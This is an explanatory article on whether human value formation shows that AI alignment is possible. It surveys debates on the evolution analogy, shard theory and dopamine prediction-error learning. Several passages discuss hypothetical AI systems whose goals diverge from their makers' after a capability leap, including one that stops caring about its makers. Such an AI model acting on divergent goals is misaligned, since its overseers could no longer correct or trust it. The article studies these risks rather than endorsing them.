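# Humans as an existence proof that learned minds can acquire robust and caring values

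## What is the argument that humans show alignment is possible?

AI alignment is the problem of building artificial intelligence systems that pursue the goals their makers intend. Researchers disagree about how hard this will be for systems far more capable than people, and both sides draw evidence from the human mind, the general intelligence they know best. Pessimists, who think alignment will probably fail, argue that natural selection favoured reproduction but produced minds that want many other things. Optimists, who think foreseeable methods will probably succeed, point to what happens within a single human life. A person's brain learns from crude reward signals such as sweetness and pain, and the person usually grows up to have fairly stable values and care about other people.

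An existence proof is an argument that something is possible because there is at least one actual case of it. The optimists' existence proof, or alignment proof for short, runs like this:

1. A human brain learns throughout life, and innate circuits that mark events as good or bad steer much of that learning.
2. Those circuits are crude. They respond to such things as sugar, injury and company, and they contain no description of honesty or of any particular person.
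3. Most people nevertheless grow up with fairly stable values, and those values include care for others.
4. So training by crude reward can produce a general intelligence with stable and caring values.
5. Brains are physical learning systems, and nothing known confines what they do to living tissue.
6. Therefore it is possible to train an AI that has stable and caring values.

The argument depends mostly on the factual claim about how people turn out and on the inference from brains to machines. Its conclusion is also modest, because alignment could be possible but rare, or possible only with methods that no one will use in time.

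### Rewards, objectives and values

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward after some of them, and adjusts itself so that whatever led to reward becomes more likely. The training objective is the quantity that this process increases. The trained system may pursue a different goal, and *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) uses a toy example to show why. Programmers reward an agent for reaching the door of a maze, and every door in training is red. Reaching a door and reaching something red earn the same reward, so nothing in training favours one goal over the other. If the programmers then move the agent to a maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors, it may head for the door, or it may head just as skilfully for the red objects.

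The move from the old mazes to the new ones is a distribution shift, meaning that the situations a mind faces differ from those it learned in. Values are robust if they persist through such a shift, or through a gain in power or ability.

The comparison with humans also requires separating reward from what a person wants. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* divides the brain into a learning subsystem, which includes the neocortex, and a steering subsystem, a largely fixed set of rules set by evolution. These rules supply signals that determine what the rest of the brain learns and when. They work somewhat like the reward functions engineers write for AI, but are far more varied.

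People's values come from learning. If a child's brain has a simple circuit that responds to sugar, and the child has only ever had sugar in lollipops, the child comes to want lollipops. A child who had only had sugar in chocolate would want chocolate instead. According to *Social drives 1*, an essay on the brain's social rewards, a desire is a learned concept that comes to seem good as an end in itself because it was active just before a reward. Desires in this sense can be for anything from a nap to world peace. The essay adds that learned desires last only while they track a real and persistent pattern in the rewards, and that the brain otherwise unlearns them. If that is right, adult values are steady partly because the rewards that maintain them are steady.

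### The argument it answers

The argument that humans are an existence proof of misalignment treats natural selection as the training process. Hubinger and colleagues write that, to a first approximation, evolution selects organisms for inclusive genetic fitness, or how well their genes spread, including through relatives. Yet people seldom care how common their genes are, and some choose not to have children. In *A central AI alignment problem*, a 2022 essay, Nate Soares writes that ancestral apes ate because they were hungry and had sex because it felt good, and could not have reasoned about fitness. Their descendants can, and they invented condoms. Soares expects an AI's abilities to leap ahead in the same way while its good behaviour fails to follow. Eliezer Yudkowsky argues more bluntly in *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons for pessimism from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, that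 hard training on a simple, exact objective did not yield minds that pursue it in "the only case we know about". The two men restated the argument in a 2025 book. The economist Hanson (2025), in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, paraphrases them as saying that nobody could easily have predicted that humans would like ice cream, sucralose or sex with contraception. Hubinger and colleagues had been more cautious, calling the comparison "to some extent, an existence proof" in a footnote and warning that they did not expect it to survive intense scrutiny.

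### Turner and Pope's reply

Yudkowsky's list also includes the claim that nobody knows how to use rewards and sensory data to make a system care about particular things in the world rather than the signals themselves. He concedes that humans ended up caring about their surroundings "at least partially", but treats this as an accident. In a 2022 essay, the alignment researchers Alex Turner and Quintin Pope instead treat it as one of the most useful facts available.

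Turner and Pope start from a puzzle in alignment theory, which is to design an AI that makes as much diamond as possible. The puzzle is meant to avoid the messiness of human values, since diamond has a precise definition, carbon atoms each bonded to four others. It is still hard, because the AI may revise its theory of physics until its old concept of diamond no longer matches anything, or it may tamper with the instruments that count the diamonds. Theorists had mostly approached the puzzle by studying idealised mathematical agents. Turner and Pope object that nobody had offered evidence that this approach would work. They argue that the formal problem may have no neat solution, and that a research direction should have evidence behind it before it gets attention.

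Some people value diamonds. They want the stone and would not accept a convincing picture of it, and they still want it after a chemistry lesson changes their idea of what it is. Some process in the brain must produce this value, even if we don't know what it is, so the question of how it works has an answer. The essay recommends making a habit of looking at how humans already manage any given part of the alignment problem.

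Turner and Pope use a thought experiment to show how odd it is to neglect this evidence. They imagine a visiting alien who has trained billions of "protein computers", generally intelligent machines, some of which have ended up with the sort of values that alignment researchers hope for. Anyone working on alignment would want to know how the alien did it. The protein computers represent people. If people prove too hard to understand at present, Turner and Pope would return to them with each new insight from machine learning and check whether it helps explain them.

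The essay disclaims extrapolating from humans to AI without knowing the mechanism, which limits its argument a good deal. It predicts that understanding how people come to value things would teach engineers how to put chosen values into a machine, whether the machine is meant to value diamonds or kindness. It does not predict that an AI will turn out kind because people often do.

The essay drew objections at once. One critic suggested that humans treat each other decently partly because they have roughly equal power, so the mechanisms would fail in a mind much stronger than everyone else. The reply in the essay's defense was that this objection is itself an extrapolation without a mechanism. No bird can lift a ton, and someone who had only watched birds might have concluded that flight does not scale, yet the aerodynamic principles that hold up a sparrow also hold up a cargo plane. This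 is a fair reply to anyone who is confident that the human case will not transfer, but it does not show that it will. The comparison also slightly favors the optimist, because flight is a case in which the principles did scale.

Another critic pointed out that humans have empathy because of evolutionary pressures that no AI will live through. Turner and Pope's side answered that evolution shaped a learning process, which builds values in each new child, and did not write those values directly. On this view, engineers would not have to repeat evolution, just as the Wright brothers did not have to re-evolve birds. The reply succeeds if human kindness comes mainly from the learning process. If it comes mainly from innate circuits, engineers would have to find out what those circuits do and write something equivalent, which is a different and possibly harder job.

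The deepest objection is that humans are a success only by the standards of the values they ended up with. Turner stresses that people do not simply maximise their innate rewards. Most would refuse a wire in the brain that stimulated their reward circuits directly if accepting it meant the death of someone they love. Measured against those circuits, as Turner acknowledges, training failed to instil its objective. Optimists call the outcome good because the people judging it hold the resulting values. In a related exchange, a critic said that a gun that has fired one bullet can fire a second, but there is no reason to expect the second to land in the same hole. Turner answers that the proposal is to learn how human values formed, not to repeat the process and hope for the same result. His argument therefore depends on neuroscience that is not yet settled.

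### Millidge's statement

Beren Millidge, who has worked in both neuroscience and machine learning, uses the phrase "existence proof" in a 2023 essay that also argues alignment is possible. Human values exist and guide what real people do, he writes, so they prove that "some level of alignment to some code of 'moral' behaviour" is possible in general intelligences. He limits the claim to "some" alignment because, as the essay also explains, human values are untidy. They contradict one another and vary with the situation, people often act against the values they profess, and a conversation or a new culture can change them dramatically. These flaws don't refute an existence proof of some alignment, but they would be a problem for an existence proof of robust alignment.

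Millidge also doubts that researchers can first learn to align an AI to any goal and then choose human values as the goal. If the way a mind acquires values limits which values it can easily acquire, the human example is evidence about both the method of alignment and the goal. He calls his account of the brain speculative and almost certainly wrong in places.

### Four claims under one name

People who say that humans show alignment to be possible may have any of four claims in mind, and each needs its own evidence.

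The weakest claim is that lifetime learning produces values. It requires only that a brain which learns from reward can come to pursue things other than reward, so a miser who loves gold is as good an example as a nurse who loves her patients. This is the claim that the diamond example supports. A pessimist can accept it and concede little, because the misalignment proof is compatible with trained minds wanting something. Evidence that what people want is mostly innate could still undermine the claim.

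It is a much stronger claim that most people come to care, meaning that they want another being's welfare for that being's sake. One caring person shows that a caring mind is possible, but someone who hopes to repeat the process needs to know how often it works and what happens when it fails. Defenders of Turner and Pope's essay point out that people differ greatly in how much they care, and that the most caring person in a thousand is only about ten halvings of the population away from the median (two multiplied by itself ten times is 1,024). They argue that if so little selection makes so much difference, the trait has room to grow. But this assumes that someone can tell who the most caring person is, and that the ranking would stay the same if people gained much more power.

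The claim most directly relevant to AI more capable than its makers is that some people care for weaker beings. Parents, pet owners and vegans are the usual examples, and the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton has added the mother whose baby controls her. Optimists need only some people to care in this way, because they want to build one kind of mind and can model it on the best human examples. The opposing evidence, which includes most of what humans do to animals, shows how people ordinarily treat weaker beings.

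The remaining claim is about evolution rather than learning within a lifetime. There are more than eight billion humans, so the species has done well by the measure evolution selects for, and Jacob Cannell and others conclude that the misalignment proof is factually wrong. This success isn't evidence that humans are caring, since a brutal species could spread its genes just as widely. The claim also fits poorly with the one about lifetime learning. Cannell argues that evolution produced roughly what it selected for, whereas Turner is content that lifetime learning did not.

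### Two uses

Turner and Pope use the human case to look for mechanisms. One well-understood person would be enough for this, and the only risk is finding nothing engineers can use. Others use the human case as evidence that AI will turn out well. For example, a contributor to the online discussion *I'm confused. What is the outer optimization target for human learning?* concludes that "evolution suggests alignment should be easy." The contributor argues that genetic fitness is hopeless to teach because the feedback is sparse and much of it arrives after the learner's death. Evolution, on this account, got around the problem with values that are easy to learn, such as food, sex, love and revenge, because a brain receives feedback on them many times within one life.

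The argument explains why the values people have are learnable, but it is less clear that it covers the values people would want an AI to have. Human values include revenge, for example, which people would probably not want in an AI. Natural selection could produce whatever goals were easy to instil, as long as they served fitness well enough in the ancestral environment, whereas the makers of an AI need to instil particular goals even if those are hard to instil.

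Pope later took a far more confident position. He and Nora Belrose argued that AI is easy to control and put the risk of human extinction from it at about 1%, a figure that *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* reports and disputes. The 2022 essay cannot support that forecast, because its disclaimer rules out the inference until someone has the mechanism. The forecast needs separate evidence about how AI systems learn. *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, a later review of the debate that Soares began, traces part of the disagreement to different pictures of that learning. Some writers imagine an AI that learns under close human supervision, and others imagine one that works things out on its own. The review is mostly pessimistic in the end. Human upbringing includes both kinds of learning, with years of supervision followed by decades without it, so either camp can point to it.

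## Is the right comparison evolution or a single human life?

Pessimists and optimists about AI alignment both cite the human mind as an existence proof, but they disagree about what trained it. Pessimists say it was natural selection, which acts on a population's genes over thousands of generations. Optimists say it was the innate reward system, which acts on one brain over one lifetime. The choice matters because the same adult can be a failure of one kind of training and a success of the other.

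### The two mappings

Natural selection and lifetime learning both have the features of any training process: an objective, something that changes in small steps, a supply of experience, and a result.

| | Evolution as the training | One lifetime as the training |
|---|---|---|
| Trainer | Natural selection | The innate reward system, plus the brain's correction of its own wrong predictions |
| What changes | The genome | The connections between neurons |
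| Objective | Inclusive genetic fitness | Reward and accurate prediction |
| One update | A shift in how common some genes are, once a generation | A small change in some connections, several times a minute at the very least |
| Training data | The lives and deaths of ancestors | Whatever one person perceives and does |
| Finished mind | The human species, or strictly the genome that builds each newborn brain | An adult, who goes on learning |
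| Nearest part of AI development | Researchers' search for good training code and reward functions | The training run that sets a network's weights |

An artificial neural network stores what it has learned in its weights, the numbers that set how strongly its units affect one another. Most AI training uses gradient descent, which calculates how a small change to each weight would affect the network's score, then adjusts all the weights slightly to improve that score.

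The evolution column fits badly at "finished mind" because a genome builds a brain that is ready to learn. Opinions about things like diamonds or contraception come later, so the evolution mapping includes a whole lifetime of learning that it doesn't show. *Tribal value acquisition*, a philosophy paper, describes how evolution and learning combine. Evolution fixed the primary rewards to track things that promoted fitness, at least in ancestral conditions, and it also selected the learning mechanisms that build further values on top of them.

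### Pope's case for the lifetime

Quintin Pope has argued since 2022 that human learning and reward circuitry are better evidence than evolution of how values arise. He first made the case in *Evolution is a bad analogy for AGI* (artificial general intelligence, or AI with abilities as broad as a person's). He gives his reasons most fully in *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023), a reply to a podcast interview with Yudkowsky.

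Pope divides every learner into three levels. The top level contains the instructions that configure learning (the genome in a person, the training code in an AI). The middle level stores what the learner has acquired (the brain's wiring or the network's weights). The bottom level is the momentary activity that applies this store to the current situation. Evolution edits the top level and has almost no direct influence on the middle one, which holds skills and values. Parents don't pass on their learned honesty through their genes, so each child has to learn it. Gradient descent, by contrast, edits the middle level directly.

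If Pope is right, ancient and modern humans are separate training runs of the same kind of learner on different data, since nobody alive today grew up in the ancestral environment. Pessimists who cite condoms and ice cream instead treat that environment as training and the modern world as deployment, and read the change in behaviour as a trained mind going astray when its situation changed. But two learners trained on different data will usually differ more than one learner does when it moves between two settings. The fair human parallel would be a person who grew up among foragers and moved to a city at thirty.

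Pope also argues that evolution missed its objective because ancestral humans had no concept of inclusive genetic fitness, so selection could never favour reward circuits that attached value to it. He compares hoping that reward circuits would later lead people to value fitness anyway to trying to land a plane at a particular airport by controlling only the shape of its fuselage at takeoff. An AI, by contrast, will presumably have some concept of human values before its training ends. But ancestral people could surely count grandchildren, and one critic observes that a person whose only motive was to have grandchildren would have left more of them. Evolution did not produce that single motive either, so a missing concept can't be the whole explanation.

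Pope explains the human taste for ice cream without any new theory. Someone eats it, hard-wired circuits deliver a strong reward, and the person becomes more inclined to seek it out. His lesson for engineers is "don't reward your AIs for taking bad actions". He admits that this is not easy, because current methods often use learned reward functions whose exact details their creators do not know. This is a large admission because it moves the difficulty from the learner to the reward, which is also where evolution's difficulty lay.

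*Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope, 2023) concerns the leap in an AI's abilities that Soares expects and calls the "sharp left turn". It explains the human leap by the difference in speed between evolution and learning within a lifetime. If a brain makes two updates a second for a generation of 20 years, it makes about 1.2 billion updates for each step evolution takes. For most of history, what people learned was lost when they died. Once culture let them pass on even one ten-thousandth of it, knowledge could accumulate roughly 100,000 times faster than genetic information. Pope argues that to repeat this, an AI developer would have to build an inner learner whose objective did not include human values, give it billions of times more optimisation than the outer process, and let it run without supervision, which he thinks no sane developer would do.

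None of this shows that the evidence favors the optimists. Pope says in a footnote that he does not find lifetime learning especially informative either, only more so than evolution, which he considers a very low bar. One rebuttal, *Response to Quintin Pope’s Evolution Provides No Evidence For the Sharp Left Turn*, likewise notes that his essay as a whole claims human history supports neither side.

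### Replies to Pope

Some critics dispute the biology. Animals passed on what they learned long before humans did, through parental teaching and imitation, and they also shape their offspring's surroundings, as beavers do with dams. In two regions of the monkey cortex, about a tenth of the neurons respond both when the monkey does something and when it watches another do it, which suggests that monkeys can learn a lot by copying. If animals could already pass on what they learned, the start of this ability cannot explain the human leap. These critics suspect that culture itself was new, and that it acted as a second evolutionary search running on many brains at once. A defender of Pope answered that animals' ways of passing on learning are far weaker than speech, since a watching monkey learns how to do something without learning why it works.

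The biology remains unsettled, which weakens Pope's argument, because his conclusion is conditional on our understanding the mechanism behind the leap. But the dispute is mainly about how suddenly abilities grew, and it does not affect his point that evolution shapes values only through the circuits it builds. Another reader has questioned whether developers will avoid the three conditions, and suggested that AI systems that reason at great length on hard problems come close to meeting them. The match is imperfect because the weights normally stay fixed during such reasoning, though the systems do a great deal of unsupervised thinking.

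*Humans aren't fitness maximizers* (Soares, 2022) responds to the simpler objection that humans do maximize fitness. It asks readers to imagine an offer to replace their enjoyment of beautiful scenery with a reasoning module that does the same job for fitness more efficiently. Most people would refuse, even with a guarantee that the change would not make them less attractive to mates. Parents love their children, but few would think almost everything of value had been lost if those children moved to silicon bodies and left their genomes behind. Soares grants that probably no small change to human psychology would greatly raise a person's fitness, since evolution would already have found it.

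Soares then makes a separate, more controversial claim. He argues that if an AI's goals included goodness only in the way human values include fitness, the future would not be particularly good, because a powerful optimiser magnifies small mismatches. The reply that evolution cannot really want anything does not reassure him, because an AI might also see its makers as too incoherent to have clear wishes, and care no more about them than people care about natural selection.

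Pope calls the misalignment between fitness and human values "near-total". The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller, commenting on Soares's essay, adds that in the late 1980s his field rejected the idea that animals decide by maximising fitness. Animals instead have many separate adaptations that respond to things such as food, mates and kin, which were correlated with fitness in the past. *Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers* gives the example of human taste, which is adapted to near-starvation and roast rabbit but now operates in a world of cheap chocolate. Soares and Pope agree about what happened to humans, but disagree about whether training an AI resembles it.

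### Byrnes's middle position

Steven Byrnes, who works on both neuroscience and AI alignment, shares Pope's doubts about the evolution analogy. In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021), he granted that developers might use an automated search to tune a learning algorithm's settings. He did not think this supported the analogy, because people would still design most of the algorithm and be able to read it. His 2025 review, *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, uses evolution as an existence proof for very general statements about learning, but not to make predictions about particular systems.

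He then restates the pessimists' worry using the lifetime comparison. Suppose a demigod called Ev designed humans 100,000 years ago and wanted them to have high genetic fitness. She gives them a powerful learning algorithm and a set of innate rewards, such as an aversion to injury and a liking for sweet things. She tests them in Africa at that time, finds that they do well, and leaves. When she returns in 2025, she finds video games, hormonal birth control, people who take drugs to suppress the hunger she gave them, and people who care intensely about the position of Jupiter. The result surprises her even though she chose every innate reward. Ev stands for the programmers, and each human life stands for a training run.

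The surprise came mostly from changes that people made to their own world. They produce ideas, keep the ones that hold up, and build on them. Each round gives them options that did not exist when Ev ran her tests. Byrnes thinks the pessimists are right that ability survives this kind of distribution shift better than values do. Failed experiments and contradictions expose a false theory, but nothing in nature corrects a bad value in the same way. He also notes that technology has drifted toward products that trigger innate rewards more strongly and directly, such as ice cream, social media and fentanyl. Many people still want nothing to do with them.

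Optimists also have a point, which Byrnes takes from Pope and Millidge. People usually know what they want long before they know how to get it. Someone with no idea how to make a super-plague can still be firmly against making one, so an AI could learn preferences that cover abilities it does not have yet. Ev was also away from her creation for 100,000 years, while AI developers can watch their AIs, test them in isolation and look inside them. Byrnes calls this important, but doubts that people will keep up with an AI that keeps making discoveries on its own. The optimistic argument also assumes that the AI's good motives are robust to begin with, which is the point in dispute.

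### Did evolution in fact succeed?

In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, Jacob Cannell (2023) accepts evolution as the comparison but argues that it succeeded in aligning humans. He scores a species by how many copies of its genes exist. If a typical great ape species scores 1, humans score more than 10,000. He argues that only this score matters, and that Soares looks instead at a detail of the design, whether individuals think about fitness. Many individuals fail to reproduce, but that is how selection works in any species. Cannell adds that some people have always cared explicitly about their lineage, from nobles concerned with their bloodlines to an ancient Sumerian who lived for the success of his descendants.

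He also predicts that if intelligence regularly broke the link between minds and reproduction, we would find traces of species that became clever and then died out, such as the ruins of elephant cities. Nobody has found any. But a critic in the discussion below the essay offers other explanations. Intelligence may be rare, or it may usually lead to a transition after which biology stops mattering, so that it happens only once. The critic favours a combination of the two. If that is right, the absence of ruins is weak evidence about how often intelligence breaks the link.

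Critics objected to using the total number of gene copies as the score, because natural selection favours genes that increase their share of the gene pool. A commenter writing as TekhneMakre illustrated the difference with two imaginary genes. Carriers of gene A reproduce slightly more than other members of the species, but each copy of A makes every member, carrier or not, reproduce slightly less. Gene B has the opposite effects, so its carriers reproduce slightly less than other members, but each copy makes every member reproduce slightly more.

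In this invented example, organisms reproduce by copying themselves, and *p* is the fraction of the population that carries the gene. With gene A, non-carriers leave an average of 1 − 0.2*p* offspring, and carriers leave 0.05 more. With gene B, non-carriers leave an average of 1 + 0.2*p* offspring, and carriers leave 0.05 fewer. Each case starts with 1,000 organisms, half of them carriers.

| | Gene A | Gene B |
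|---|---|---|
| Offspring per carrier | 0.95 | 1.05 |
| Offspring per non-carrier | 0.90 | 1.10 |
| Carriers in the next generation | 475 of 925 | 525 of 1,075 |
| New share of carriers | 51.4% | 48.8% |

Gene A now has fewer copies but a larger share, while gene B has more copies but a smaller share. A gene's new share is its old share, *p*, times the average offspring of its carriers divided by the average offspring of the whole population, so it rises whenever carriers have more offspring on average than non-carriers. An effect that adds or subtracts the same number of offspring for everyone cannot change whether the share rises or falls. After enough generations every organism carries A, each leaves 0.85 offspring, and the species shrinks by 15% a generation. Gene B disappears, although a population of only its carriers would have grown by 15% a generation.

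Cannell replied that A might fail in the long run by being too successful, and that selection between larger groups would then work against it. Organisms do have many defences against genes that spread at the body's expense. His critic answered that selection between genes within a species accounts for the vast majority of selection, and that arguments about misalignment refer to that process. TekhneMakre had already allowed that selection comes closer to favouring total numbers while a species has room to expand, as humans did for much of their history, but the room eventually runs out.

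This objection damages Cannell's score because average relative fitness across a species is fixed by definition, so eight billion people cannot, as a group, be doing well at it. To find out whether humans pursue it, we have to compare what they do with what they could do. Byrnes points out that if people wanted genetic fitness for its own sake, men would bid their life savings for the chance to be sperm donors. Cannell's weaker claim, that the arrival of intelligence did not drive humans to extinction, still holds. Byrnes accepts that humans have so far done much better than failing completely.

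### Contraception and the meaning of fitness

Contraception looks like the clearest case of people acting against selection. One participant in the discussion of Cannell's essay put world fertility in 2023 at 2.3 children per woman, a little above the roughly 2.1 that keeps a population stable. Byrnes notes that most countries are well below that level. The participant expected groups with higher fertility to become most of the population, in which case selection would raise fertility again. Others doubted that selection can act quickly enough, because culture changes family size within a generation or two and has lowered it in almost every society that grew rich.

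In *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*, Kaj Sotala (2023) argues that the example is misleading because people limited their families through infanticide and neglect long before modern contraception. Foragers, for whom children are a burden, have smaller families than farmers, for whom children are an asset. On this view, evolution gave humans a way of weighing children against other things, and that way of weighing them still works as it always did. Modern life may have made people's circumstances more like those of foragers.

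Sotala's larger argument is that fitness was never the target. Imagine a breeder who likes pale moths and lets mostly pale ones breed. In his worked example, the gene for paleness rises from 60% of the gene pool to 67.5% in one generation, which gives it a calculated fitness of 45 against 32.5 for its rival. Those figures reflect how strongly the breeder favours paleness, but the breeder is not trying to maximise fitness. In nature the favoured trait also keeps changing. Bacteria that make a toxin and its antidote kill off their competitors until only immune bacteria remain. The toxin then wastes energy, so selection removes it and later the antidote, and the cycle can begin again. If selection favoured caring for children and sexual jealousy, Sotala argues, we should ask whether people still have those motives, and they do. He takes this as weak evidence that an AI trained steadily on one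 goal would keep it.

One critic replied that moth colour does not change at random. Whichever colour helps moths survive becomes more common, so survival and reproduction describe the target of selection better than any colour does. The critic added that the misalignment proof requires only that old human drives have new consequences, not that they disappear. Curiosity and the fear of death are ancient, but for most of history people could do little about disease. Eventually those same drives led them to wipe out smallpox. An AI's drives could likewise stay the same while its behaviour changed beyond recognition. Sotala accepted this form of the argument and rejected only the stronger claim that human history gives good reason to expect an AI to depart from its goal beyond recognition.

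### How far the two proofs conflict

A couple who use contraception and adopt an unrelated child are doing badly at spreading their genes, so they illustrate the misalignment proof. They also care about the child's welfare for the child's own sake, the kind of value that training can produce according to the alignment proof. Both descriptions are true, because the first concerns how selection shaped the gene pool and the second concerns how reward and experience shaped two brains.

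The two proofs would contradict each other only if they were read as general laws, one that training always fails to instil its objective and the other that it always succeeds. Byrnes rejects both laws in his exchange with Cannell. He holds that a learner trained on an objective may not come to want it, and that evolution is a fair example. He also holds that a learner can come to want it, since among billions of people there is almost certainly someone who understands genetic fitness and wants to maximise it. But he declines to use evolution to estimate how probable either outcome is for an AI.

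Optimists who compare AI training to a single human life still have to account for evolution, however, because it designed the reward circuits that train human brains. It had an enormous number of attempts and little risk that any single failure would end everything. Developers who want an AI to learn values the way a child does have to supply the upbringing and also the reward circuits, which evolution supplied for humans.

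## How does a brain trained by reward come to have values?

Evolution gave people reward circuits that respond to things like sugar and injury, yet adults want many things those circuits cannot detect. The first step toward these wants is learning to expect a reward. Neuroscientists understand this step fairly well and can describe it with an equation that matches recordings from single neurons. Explanations of how expecting a reward such as juice could lead to something like loyalty are still largely theoretical.

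### Learning from surprise

Suppose a small child finds a juice pouch, picks it up and drinks. The sweetness triggers an innate reward signal. The child's brain compares this reward with the one it had predicted, and the difference is the prediction error. A positive error raises the value of whatever came just before the reward, and a negative error lowers it. "Value" here means only how much future reward the learner expects from a situation. After enough pouches, just seeing or thinking of one has value.

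Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto brought a formula for this, the temporal-difference rule, into psychology in the early 1980s:

V(s) ← V(s) + α × [r + γ × V(next) − V(s)]

V(s) is the current value of a situation s, r is the reward received on leaving it, and V(next) is the value of the situation that follows. The learning rate α sets how far one experience moves the value. The discount γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less than immediate ones. The part in square brackets is the prediction error. Because V(next) estimates all the reward still to come, the learner can correct its prediction at every step without waiting for the final outcome.

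Suppose the juice is worth 1 to the child, the learning rate is 0.5, the discount is 0.9, and every value starts at zero. The child sees the pouch, then holds it, then drinks. Pouches turn up unpredictably, so the moment before one appears keeps a value of zero.

| Pouch | Error when it appears | Error on picking it up | Error at the juice | New value of seeing it | New value of holding it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
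| 1st | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 2nd | 0 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.23 | 0.75 |
| 3rd | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.88 |
| 4th | 0.41 | 0.34 | 0.13 | 0.62 | 0.94 |

With the first pouch, only the juice causes an error, and half of that error is added to the value of holding a pouch. Picking up the second pouch moves the child from a state worth 0 to one worth 0.5. The error is 0.9 × 0.5 − 0 = 0.45, so the sight of the pouch gains value before the child drinks. After many pouches, holding one is worth 1 and seeing one is worth 0.9. The juice no longer causes an error, and the only remaining error, 0.81, comes when a pouch appears. If instead the fifth pouch is empty, the error at the moment of drinking is 0 − 0.94 = −0.94, and the value of holding a pouch falls by half.

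### What dopamine recordings support

Dopamine neurons, midbrain cells that release the chemical dopamine, behave much like the errors in the table. *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) reviews recordings from monkeys that learned to touch a lever when a small light came on to get a drop of fruit juice. Early in training, most of the neurons fired a short burst just after the juice. After several days they fired at the light instead, and the juice had no effect. When a monkey got no juice because of a mistake, their firing fell below its resting rate at the moment the juice was due, more than a second after the light, with nothing in between to mark the time. The paper also simulates the temporal-difference rule with two cues and a later reward. Over repeated trials, the error moved from the reward to the earlier cue, and leaving out the reward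 produced a sharp dip.

The rule also explains why animals sometimes fail to learn. A rat that has learned that a light predicts food will learn nothing about a sound later added to the light, because the light already predicts the food and there is no error to learn from. Psychologists call this blocking, and it allows a test of whether dopamine causes learning or merely accompanies it. If a burst of dopamine acts as an error signal, supplying one artificially should make the animal learn about the added cue. Technology Networks, a science news site, describes a 2013 experiment by Steinberg and colleagues that used blocking in this way. It reports that researchers using optogenetics, which lets them switch chosen neurons on with light, confirmed that the link between dopamine and learning is causal.

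Some of the gaps were clear from the start. The dopamine neurons responded the same way to a morsel of apple and a drop of juice, so an animal that learned from this signal alone might approach food when it was thirsty. Puffs of air and drops of salty water did not produce the bursts, which suggested that another system handles punishment. Schultz and colleagues also had to assume a mechanism for tracking time after a cue, because almost nothing was known about how the brain does this.

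Later work has complicated the original account without overturning it. *Explaining Dopamine through Prediction Errors and Beyond* (Gershman, Assad and colleagues, 2024) calls that account "probably too simple" and says it does not explain everything dopamine does in behaving animals. Qian, Burrell and colleagues (2025), in *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*, measured dopamine in mice while changing how well a cue predicted its outcome. According to a commentary, *What dopamine teaches depends on what the brain believes* (2025), the signal tracked prediction errors calculated from the mouse's own beliefs about what was happening and when. The commentary treats this as support for the temporal-difference rule against its recent challengers. *Dopamine and learning* (Piquet, Tensaouti and Parkes, 2025) discusses another study, which found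 that dopamine drives learning through prediction errors and does not simply make the reward seem better.

The calculation may also need only a simple circuit. The Transmitter's *Reward learning algorithm hardwired into dopamine circuit* covers unpublished mouse data suggesting that just two types of neuron are central to it. That would fit the existence proof, which relies on a training system simple enough for a genome to specify. But the evidence comes from monkeys, rats and mice learning about juice, food and water, and these experiments did not test whether the same rule applies to honesty or friendship.

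### From predictions to wants

A predicted reward affects behaviour once the brain uses it to compare options. Schultz and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated creature in an arena of coloured blocks, where blue blocks hold the most reward and red ones the least. The creature stores only three numbers, one for each colour. When it looks towards a place with more blue, its predicted reward rises, which produces a positive prediction error before it has moved or eaten anything. The creature can then head in that direction. People can presumably do something similar by imagining a plan, which becomes attractive if the imagined result has value.

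In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Byrnes describes two kinds of learning that happen together every waking second. One builds a model of the world and finds plans within it, and the other adjusts desires to fit the innate rewards. Someone who hears that Kampala is the capital of Uganda gains no new desire, but someone who tries a new activity and finds it very pleasant will want to do it again. Desires can also disappear, as when depression makes a person's old pleasures unpleasant. And a person can have a desire for years without acting on it. Byrnes, for example, wants to visit Paris but has never been there.

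### Shard theory

Pope and Turner's 2022 theory of human values starts from this kind of learning. They define a value as a contextual influence on decisions, meaning a learned push towards certain actions that becomes active in certain situations, and they call these influences shards. Their main example is a baby who likes juice. Reward first strengthens something like a rule to grab the juice pouch when it is within reach. It then strengthens moving to get near a pouch, and later working out where one might be when none is in sight. By this stage the baby is steering towards a thing in the world, which is more than a reflex.

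*The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a short summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, where Turner was then a postdoctoral researcher, applies the same steps to friendship. A friend's smile triggers reward. In a process called credit assignment, the brain then picks out the earlier thoughts that led to the reward, such as deciding to meet the friend or tell a joke, and makes them more likely. If this happens often enough, it leaves a lasting influence in favour of seeing the friend. Why a smile is rewarding in the first place is a question about innate social rewards.

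Pope and Turner's definition is broader than the usual meaning of values. It includes a fondness for doughnuts and would include a habit of reaching for a phone. But it fits the evidence that things in front of people trigger the effects of learned rewards. *Shard theory is it true for humans*, a review of the theory by writers familiar with neuroscience, describes a 2016 experiment in which volunteers searched for circles of particular colours, some of which earned money. The colours that had earned money kept catching the volunteers' attention, and the effect was stronger in people who released more dopamine.

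The same review argues that shard theory leaves out a good deal. People can direct their attention from the top down, as when a dieter remembers the diet and reaches for water. They also learn by imitation from infancy, and most of the ideas behind their long-term plans probably come from what others have told or shown them. The review adds that a dog raised with the same experiences as a child would still end up with different values, so the structure of the brain must matter as well as the history of rewards. These are fair criticisms of the theory as a complete account, but they do less to weaken the claim that matters most for the existence proof, that reward can leave a person wanting things in the world.

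When experimenters starve rats of salt, the rats become drawn to a signal that predicts extremely salty water, even before they taste the water again. This is harder for any theory of stored values to explain. If the signal's value were only a record of past rewards, it would have stayed unattractive until the rats tasted the water and liked it. So the brain can recalculate what something is worth from the body's present needs, and a table like the one for the juice pouch cannot represent that.

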